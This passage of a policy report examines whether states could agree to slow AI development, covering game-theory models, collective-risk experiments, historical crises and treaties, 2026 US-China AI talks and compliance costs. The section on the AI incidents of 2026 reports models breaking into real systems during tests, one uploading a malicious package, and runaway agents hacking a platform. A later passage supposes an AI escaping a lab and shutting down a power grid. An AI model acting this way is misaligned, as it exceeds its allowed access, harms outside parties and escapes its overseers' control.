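Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide their progress for a fixed time before they release a model, so a firm that breaks its word can build a lead before its rival reacts. At a high hazard, pacing survives any delay. Between the limits, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and the longest tolerable delay increases with the hazard. With the numbers above, a steady hazard and a discount rate of 3, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 makes that delay about three times as long.

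By contrast, Roussel and colleagues think states would be more willing to pause if they were unsure how far ahead or behind they were in the race. Both views could be right, since a state may be unsure of its position and still see quickly when its rival breaks a promise.

States differ from these firms in ways that could make pacing easier or harder to sustain. The firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society, as a government should. But the firms compete for gradual gains, and a state that expected a decisive victory would have a stronger reason to race. The firms also know exactly where the safety line is, which no government does.

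### Experiments with a danger line

Economists and biologists have studied shared dangers in the laboratory, usually as a model of climate change. Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard design in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay up to €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

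Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target at a 90% risk, one at 50%, and none at 10%. A student who paid a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded, while one who paid nothing in a group that failed kept an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Players therefore responded to how likely the loss was, but half the groups failed even at 90% risk, when cooperation was clearly worth it.

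Those groups knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2012 that cooperation collapses when players do not know where the danger line is, whereas uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference. They then measured how much uncertainty about the line players can tolerate in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). In that experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten, again with ten groups in each treatment. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The group needed 150 chips on average, but the range of possible numbers varied between treatments.

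An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip cuts the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range of 20, it cuts the risk by five points, which is worth only €0.75. The benefit equals the cost at a range of 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost. If the range is narrower, the players face a coordination game and can trust one another to contribute, but if it is wider, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

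| Chips needed | Groups that ruled out a catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 treatment still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, but widening the range by ten chips left groups with no chance.

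The effect is weaker when people play repeatedly, as states do. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold and a 42% chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. A warning halfway through that placed the threshold within 10% of $120 raised the chance to 61%, although with so few groups this could have been luck. A warning that placed it within 30% did not help.

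Even the groups with the better warning took a large risk. They would have been completely safe if each member had paid a fair share of $22, but only two groups in ten paid enough in total. On average, the groups paid slightly more than $120, the middle of the range.

### What an uncertain line implies for AI

No government knows how much compute or capability would lead to a loss of control. A state deciding whether to train a larger model is like a player deciding whether to save the price of a chip. Training the model probably adds only a little to the risk, and the state gets most of the benefit while other states share the danger.

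An AI agreement could still succeed. The players stood to lose only €15, and people can tolerate more uncertainty about where the line is when they have more to lose. A catastrophe from superintelligence would be so much worse that states might cooperate even if they had little idea where the line was. But restraint would also require them to give up far more than a chip, and nobody has measured the potential loss or the sacrifice for AI.

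In the climate experiments, one player's extra contribution could make up for another's failure to pay. AI also differs from climate change because a single state that exceeds the limit can endanger everyone, however cautious the others are.

Tests of AI systems for dangerous capabilities might serve as an early warning, but they would have to be precise, and they might show that the danger is closer than expected. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, had 750 participants play a game in groups of five. Halfway through, they told some groups that the tipping point was closer than they had thought, so that they needed about 150 tokens instead of 100 to avoid it. The groups that got the warning contributed more, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150, compared with 28% of groups that had faced an uncertain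 tipping point around 150 from the start. When groups knew exactly where the tipping point was, all of them reached a target of 100, but only 64% reached a target of 150. Knowing where the danger lies may not be enough if avoiding it is expensive.

States could instead agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on the compute used for training. They would then know when someone had exceeded it, even if the real danger began at a different point. However, while fear of catastrophe deters a state from crossing the real danger threshold, only the other members' response can deter it from exceeding the agreed limit. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about climate change and recommend measures such as trade restrictions.

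### How governments, experts and the public judge the danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control over AI as harmful, although they accept that there is little prospect of a moratorium at present. Much of their evidence dates from 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and 43% of respondents in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction.

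Newer polls also find widespread concern among Americans. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. YouGov asked a different question in 2023, so the two figures do not prove that concern has grown. The word "someday" also leaves the timing open. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found in 2025 that 64% of Americans opposed developing it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

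People who build AI have become more willing to call for restraint. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. They evidently think the danger is close enough to justify slowing down, but they don't decide government policy.

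Governments have shown mixed levels of concern about AI. Besides the Bletchley Declaration, Roussel and colleagues cite the US executive order on AI safety of October 2023 and the new AI safety institutes as signs of concern. But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 emphasised national leadership. Other events made the rewards of advanced AI look closer. Shortly after the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build it, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. An accident might change governments' views more than polls or open letters have.

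### When rivals disagree or do not believe each other

All these calculations depend on the danger governments perceive, and two governments may perceive it differently. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a fact that both states face and leave differing beliefs to future work. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks.

Suppose two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with *σ* at 0.1. If one believes *C* is 10 and the other believes it is 1, the first will pause and the second will race, whatever happens. The cautious state then has only an 18% chance of winning and still faces most of the danger. Its best hope is to change its rival's mind, which a treaty text alone would not do.

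States can also agree about the danger and race anyway. If both believe *C* is 5, each should pause when it thinks the other is at least 20% likely to pause. But if each is 90% sure that the other takes the danger lightly and will race, both will race. Even if a race is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman believe, a government needs to be confident that its rival thinks so too. This is why Abraham and colleagues want coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks, which means that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

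A warning from a rival is hard to trust because a state that planned to race would also want its competitor to stop. Warnings from the state that leads in AI are especially suspect. Critics in the United States say that government intervention in AI could mainly protect the companies that are ahead, and a state that is behind could make the same objection to a treaty that froze the leader's advantage.

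## Whether crises bring agreements

An accident that two rival governments have both seen is harder for either to dismiss than a warning from the other, which may seem self-serving. Such an accident can therefore give them common knowledge of the danger, which is one reason to expect states to agree on AI only after a scare. The table lists three crises that people often cite in support of this idea and two that count against it.

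| Crisis | Agreement | Time taken | What states agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | 8 months | A direct telegraph link between Washington and Moscow | Any limit on weapons |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Underground tests and the size of arsenals |
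| Chernobyl disaster, April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Prompt notice of accidents and a procedure for requesting help | Reactor safety standards and compensation |
| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | A 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1998 | A complete phase-out |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968, the first worldwide agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons | 23 years | No spread of nuclear weapons to new states | A deadline for existing nuclear powers to disarm |
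| Covid-19, a declared pandemic from March 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 62 months | Cooperation on prevention, research and supplies | Detailed rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines |

### Three crises that agreements followed

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to encode, send and translate. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments later set up a hotline to fix the delays that the crisis had exposed, though both had already included fast communication links in disarmament proposals earlier in 1962.

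The crisis's contribution to the test ban is harder to judge. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the public had worried about radioactive fallout for even longer. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered a ban that exempted underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections. The Soviet Union refused it but accepted much the same terms a year later. The crisis may have changed Khrushchev's mind, but so may the Soviet Union's worsening quarrel with China. France and China stayed out of the treaty, while the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and tested more often than before.

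Chernobyl is the clearest case of a crisis leading to an agreement. After the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on rules for reporting accidents and helping the countries affected, but governments would accept only voluntary guidelines. In 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Experts met in Vienna that summer and turned the guidelines into two treaties in about four weeks. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, point out that Cold War tensions had previously blocked such binding conventions.

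However, joining these treaties required little of states. A party to the notification convention has few duties until it has an accident, and the assistance convention does not oblige any state to send help. Governments took another eight years to agree on a binding convention on reactor safety.

Scholars disagree most about the ozone hole. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the atmosphere over Antarctica was losing much of its ozone each spring. Two months earlier, governments had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer that committed them to research but not to any cuts. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had little effect on the talks that followed. Nobody yet knew what caused it, and negotiators relied on forecasts that left it out. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994)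 that the hole mattered anyway, because it made ozone loss feel like a crisis and precaution seem sensible.

The dates support Benedick on the narrower point. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol about two weeks before scientists announced firm evidence that industrial chemicals were causing the ozone hole. The hole probably had more influence on the next round of talks in 1990, when governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. By then, substitutes had begun to look affordable. Of the agreements that followed these three crises, the Montreal Protocol demanded the most, took the longest, and had the weakest link to a sudden fright.

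### Two crises that did not bring quick agreement

Hiroshima frightened governments at least as much as any of these events. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons, but the talks soon stalled over the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. Governments feared the bomb but also saw the advantage of having it. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project, which carried out its first test in 1949.

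An AI disaster could have the same double effect. If a system escaped from a laboratory and shut down a foreign power grid, governments would see that they might lose control of such systems, but their generals would also see that the systems could be used as weapons. The Chernobyl accident did not have this second effect, because no state wanted a reactor that exploded.

Covid-19 offered no prize of that kind either, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already had binding rules on disease outbreaks. Even so, its members did not decide to negotiate a new agreement until December 2021, and they missed their deadline of May 2024. When they approved the text a year later, 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. The United States was absent because President Trump had ordered it in January 2025 to leave the WHO.

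The hardest question was what countries that share samples of a new pathogen should get in return, such as vaccines made from them. Negotiators deferred it to an annex, and no state could sign the agreement until the annex was settled. This dispute over who gets what lasted much longer than the fear did.

### How a crisis is supposed to work

Wilkinson and colleagues explain how a crisis could break a deadlock. The process begins with a "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds public attention. Leaders who had noticed only a rule's drawbacks now also notice the harm that can come from not having one. Companies, ministries and legislators that would normally block the rule find it harder to do so, and authority passes temporarily to a few officials and experts.

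The people responding to a crisis have little time, so they use texts and institutions that already exist. Then attention moves elsewhere and opponents regroup. Governments go back to ordinary bargaining over anything they have not settled by then.

Chernobyl fits this account at every step. With Covid-19, attention rose and faded as expected, but governments had no draft that settled who would get the vaccines. The atomic talks failed at an earlier step because the two governments themselves opposed international control. Each feared for its security, and the shock of the bomb made those fears worse.

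Wilkinson and colleagues identify four conditions that help determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules. People must see the event as a shared crisis and not as one firm's mistake, somebody must have the authority to act and others must accept it, there must be an established way to coordinate, and the main players' incentives must align. The last condition seems to explain most of the difference between 1945 and 1986. Every government wanted to hear about its neighbours' nuclear accidents, but the United States and the Soviet Union wanted opposite things from atomic control.

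### The Chatham House plan for an AI crisis

The paper's case for preparing now is that present diplomacy is unlikely to produce an agreement. In its account, the United States gains nothing by accepting international limits on its AI companies, because it could regulate them itself, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Less powerful countries want access to AI more than they want rules for it. Wilkinson and colleagues think better summits would not change these positions, but a financial collapse, the misuse of an autonomous weapon or a loss of control over an AI system might.

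The main proposal is to write treaties before they are needed, as "off-the-shelf" frameworks and separate modules that governments could adopt quickly, with limits on unacceptable risks already in the text. Government institutes that test AI for safety would get formal powers to respond to a crisis, with the conditions for using them set in advance. Engineers would develop ways to shut down a model or send out an urgent repair.

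The plan also calls for diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotline, and for companies to share more of what they know, because they hold most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. It would require governments to spend much more. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years, which the paper estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

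One objection is that frightened governments make bad rules. A crisis may push aside opponents who would have caught a mistake. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance. A text that experts have debated for two years should be better than one they write in two weeks, but whoever drafts a treaty in advance has to guess what kind of crisis will come. Rules for shutting down a runaway model would do little if thousands of ordinary trading systems together caused a market crash. Dividing the treaty into separate modules would help, but only if one of them covered the crisis that occurred.

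Another objection is that the historical cases can show how a crisis might help states reach an agreement, but not how often it does. To find out whether crises make agreements more likely, one would have to compare how often states agree after a crisis with how often they agree without one. The paper studies the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19 in detail, partly because governments responded to them in different ways. It treats Covid-19 as a cautionary tale, so the cases are not all successes, but all three were crises that drew a large response. The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty, and states agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 without a disaster in either place first.

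A crisis would also leave some of the barriers in place. China would have just as much reason to keep inspectors away from its models after an accident as before. If the cause were unclear, each government might suspect the other of an attack. A plan that relies on a crisis also needs one bad enough to change minds but mild enough to recover from, and in the worst case, a loss of control over superintelligence might leave no chance to negotiate.

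### The AI incidents of 2026

Several AI companies disclosed smaller scares in the summer of 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

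Anthropic disclosed the four cases between 30 July and 9 September. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. In another incident, runaway AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management.

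These events showed that a model could leave its test environment and cause trouble for strangers. Until then, people had mostly argued about whether this could happen. The events were far smaller in scale than Chernobyl, but they attracted attention, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics.

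### A channel for AI incidents

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a Chinese list of the summit's eight results, puts AI seventh.

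Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. That was more than two months before Anthropic's first disclosure, so the timing does not support a simple account in which the incidents led the two governments to talk. The agreement also revived earlier talks between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

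The incidents may have had more to do with the emergency line. The May announcement mentioned only a dialogue. On 20 September, after the disclosures, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line. Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides should agree on the main risks and gave runaway agents as an example, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. In the same interview, he discussed the Hugging Face hack.

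This is the closest thing to evidence of a link, but it isn't very strong. It shows that Bessent had the incidents in mind when he described the line, but not that they were the reason for it. He treated the hack mainly as a matter of company responsibility and added that the laboratories could slow their research at any time. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the growing number of incidents made the long gap in official talks remarkable. Xiao was commenting on a dialogue that the leaders had already approved.

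There is also little sign that the incidents weakened opposition to strict rules. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi stressed human control. When the two leaders agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

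Like the agreements governments made soon after Cuba and Chernobyl, the channel helps them talk about an accident but sets no limits. So far it is also vaguer. The 1963 hotline memorandum specified the equipment at each end and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Public statements about the AI channel did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

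A government has reasons to keep quiet about an accident, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl in 1986. A warning about an AI accident could embarrass a leading company or reveal what its newest model can do. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact between the two governments before an emergency, which might make such warnings easier to send and to believe.

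### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November about the next round, Bessent said he hoped the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to communicate more about AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, which sounds more like a plan for future talks than a result of talks already held. As of early December, neither government appears to have published any exchange of testing methods or rules for the incident channel.

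Bessent announced the main result the next day: the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The new agreement probably requires little change from either country for now, unless one of them was planning to let AI start a major operation by itself. It also does not cover the development of frontier AI. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

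BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on AI safety, but neither government appears to have confirmed it. The two countries kept competing throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted afterwards that the military understanding was unrelated to competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

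## What compliance costs and who bears it

A government that joins an AI agreement can lose the technological lead that Bessent wanted to protect. The country may also lose income and growth because companies release new products later or not at all. Somebody has to pay for administration, such as the officials who collect reports and the engineers who run tests. A party also can't change its policy as freely when circumstances change.

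When a country complies with an AI treaty, AI companies, their investors and their customers are the first to bear the lost income, while a lost military advantage affects the whole country. A treaty can therefore be good for a country and still have determined opponents there.

### Whose benefits count

Suppose ten states face a shared danger. A state that restrains itself loses 10, and its restraint makes each of the ten, itself included, better off by 3. No state will restrain itself alone, because it would lose 10 and get only 3 back, although the group would gain 30. If all ten restrain themselves, each loses 10 and gains 30. A treaty can help by making each state's restraint depend on the others'.

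Suppose one of the ten is less exposed to the danger, and each act of restraint is worth only 0.5 to it. Even if everyone complied, it would give up 10 and gain 5. Its restraint would still be worth 27.5 to the group, but the other nine could not make joining worthwhile just by promising to comply, so they would have to offer it different terms.

A country that expects to pay much more than it receives is unlikely to be an enthusiastic member of an agreement. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States was in this position on climate change but not on the ozone layer. He accepts that moral commitments and reputation also influence governments, which do spend billions on foreign aid. Posner and Sunstein (2008), in *Global Warming and Social Justice*, add that a climate agreement could benefit the world while its costs and benefits differed radically between countries.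 Orszag and Dinan (2008), then at the US Congressional Budget Office, replied to Sunstein that a global system of incentives would lower the total cost but would be much less likely to change who benefits.

### What two treaties were worth to the United States

The table shows the estimates that Sunstein compares. The Montreal figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in billions of 1990 dollars.

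| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same ozone cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same climate cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal estimates come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), and Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* also uses them. The analysis counted costs up to 2075 and benefits to people born before then. It estimated that the treaty was worth about $170 to the United States for every dollar it cost, and that acting alone would have been worth $65 per dollar. The United States therefore gained by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

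The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts added $2.2 trillion to its benefits at no extra cost. Without controls, the ozone layer would shrink by 50% by 2100. American cuts alone would reduce that loss only to 49%, while the treaty would limit it to 1.2%.

EPA published these figures five months after the Senate approved the treaty, so they can't explain the decision to join, but an earlier analysis might. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical about regulation, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would bring benefits worth about 100 times the cost. It thought a further 30% cut was probably justified too. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that published the council's memo, describes a cabinet split over that further cut. On 18 June President Reagan wrote in his diary that he did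 not yet have the answers, but by 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and EPA supported.

The Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery". It believes the economic analysis must have mattered, but also credits Secretary of State George Shultz and points out that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration. The State Department also argued that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force EPA to restrict American companies anyway, while their foreign competitors carried on. Compared with that outcome, the treaty cost American industry very little.

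In estimating costs, EPA did not count temporary layoffs, administration or unknown hazards from the replacement chemicals, and it assumed that industry would adopt new methods quickly. Its estimate of benefits omitted the pain of skin cancer and most of the damage to forests and marine life. Nearly all the benefits came from avoided cancer deaths, which EPA valued at $3 million each. EPA used a low discount rate of 2% a year, which gives great weight to distant benefits. At 6%, the avoided deaths were still worth about 12 times the costs, so the treaty's advantage does not depend on these choices.

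### How substitutes changed minds

Complying with the Montreal Protocol was cheap largely because companies could substitute other chemicals for the ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). DuPont, the world's largest producer, had resisted regulation in the 1970s, when one of its executives told senators that the link with ozone was "purely speculative", but by 1986 it supported an international freeze.

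Sunstein finds the reasons for this change unclear but suggests several. DuPont had made progress on substitutes, and CFCs were not very profitable. The United States had also banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, which gave American companies an early reason to look for alternatives and less to lose from a treaty. These companies expected to do better than foreign competitors in the market for new chemicals, which a treaty would enlarge. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to countries outside the treaty.

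Britain later made the same change. It opposed deep cuts while its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, earned large export revenues from CFCs. By 1990 the company saw that it could profit from substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

Forecasters struggled to predict the cost of the switch away from CFCs. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared forecasts with later market prices. Forecasts from 1986 were much too high for the two main CFCs and slightly too low for a third, while those from August 1988 appear to have been too low. So whether the treaty cost less than expected, as Sunstein states, depends on which forecast one uses. Overestimates seem more common in general. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) found that the forecast was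 too high for 12 of 25 environmental and workplace rules and too low for six.

### Why Kyoto looked like a bad deal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Sunstein's figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are not an official estimate. The $325 billion cost assumes that rich countries could trade emission permits among themselves. The cost would be $91 billion with worldwide trading and $852 billion without effective trading. All three costs far exceed the $12 billion benefit.

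Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, but they expected little benefit from the Kyoto Protocol. They estimated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it required modest cuts from rich countries and none from China or India. Whether an agreement about a serious danger is worthwhile depends on how much of that danger it removes.

The US government's own estimates of what the Kyoto Protocol would cost the country varied widely. The Clinton White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998) concluded that the United States could meet its target "at a relatively modest cost", which the Council of Economic Advisers put at $7 billion to $12 billion a year. Also in 1998, the Energy Information Administration's *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity*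 estimated a cost of up to $397 billion for 2010, or 4.2% of national income.

GAO's *Climate Change* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, explains the gap. The lowest estimate let the United States buy cheap reductions abroad, including from important developing countries, while the highest assumed it would make every cut at home. If the council had also ruled out foreign purchases, its figure would have been $54 billion to $60 billion, about eight times its lowest estimate. That leaves a difference of about sevenfold, most of which probably arose because the energy agency used another type of economic model that included short-term disruption such as unemployment. The agency also assumed slightly faster growth, which would mean more emissions to cut. Politicians could choose the number that suited them. In 2002 a White House official told senators that Kyoto would have cost "up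 to $400 billion", the highest of the energy agency's six estimates.

Sunstein's comparison probably makes Kyoto look worse than it was. A lower discount rate would greatly increase the treaty's estimated benefits, and the treaty might have led to a broader one. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss. But the wider range of activities gives governments another reason to expect high costs, so the objection supports the main conclusion.

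### Concentrated losers and the Senate

National totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* argues, against Sunstein, that a country's total costs and benefits are a limited guide to what its politicians will do. Suppose a treaty costs ten companies $1 billion each and saves each of 300 million people $50. The country gains $5 billion overall, but each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying against the treaty, while very few of the people who would save $50 will contact a senator to support it.

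Opponents of Kyoto had much to lose. One study predicted that the treaty would eliminate 2.4 million jobs and cost the average household $2,700 a year. The Energy Information Administration notes that industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, helped support the study. Sunstein considers its figures wildly inflated, but they were widely publicized. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the administration's low cost estimate, a speaker cited studies by industry, labour and agriculture groups that put possible job losses at up to two million. The ozone treaty had fewer committed opponents because its largest potential loser had come to support it. The treaty's benefits were also easy to picture. Americans had more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays after hearing that CFCs might cause skin cancer.

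The US Constitution makes opposition more powerful because 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. Each state elects two senators, so an industry with enough influence in 17 states could stop a treaty that most Americans supported.

The Senate made its views clear before both treaties. In 1987 it voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone, and the following March it approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, it voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that did not also set new limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed negotiators that the Senate lacked the votes to approve such an agreement. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the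 Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

The exemption for developing countries can't be the whole explanation, because the Montreal Protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply and the Senate did not object. The Senate seems to have opposed concessions to poorer countries only when the treaty was expensive.

In the United States, an AI treaty would need the Senate's approval. A president could avoid the vote by making a political commitment instead, but the next president could drop it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety.

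### What AI commitments would cost different states

The costs of an AI agreement depend on both the rule and the state. The table compares the main costs of four possible rules.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | State with no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Staff time, and clues to how it builds its models | Staff time, and clues to how far behind it is | Almost nothing |
| Safety standard | Later releases, and a smaller lead if rivals ignore the rule | Slower catching up | Later access to new models |
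| Compute cap | The use of its extra chips | Little until its own training reaches the cap | Lost business if it makes chips or hosts data centres |
| Pause | Growth, and possibly its lead | Growth, and its chance to overtake | Later access to medical and economic gains |

Even a duty to report has drawbacks for the leading states. Leicht points out in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a government may have strategic reasons to hide a model's size or the compute used to train it. Stronger rules require more checking by outsiders, and Leicht thinks this makes such rules politically unacceptable to the United States and China at present.

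What a country loses by adopting a safety standard depends on who else adopts it. If a standard delayed American releases by two months and China ignored it, the United States would lose more than a quarter of its average seven-month lead. If both countries applied it, the gap would stay the same and the main cost would be two months of lost income.

A compute cap would divide the leader and the follower more sharply. A cap just above the follower's largest training run would stop the leader and leave the follower free to catch up. If states were instead each limited to their present share of the world's chips, the leader would keep its advantage and the follower would have reason to refuse.

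A pause costs the most. The worked example in Gan's game sets that cost at only 0.2 for each state and has no separate term for the growth and medical progress that a pause delays. Raising the cost to 0.3 would end cooperation before month 12 instead of at month 18.9, and above about 0.44 the agreement could not begin.

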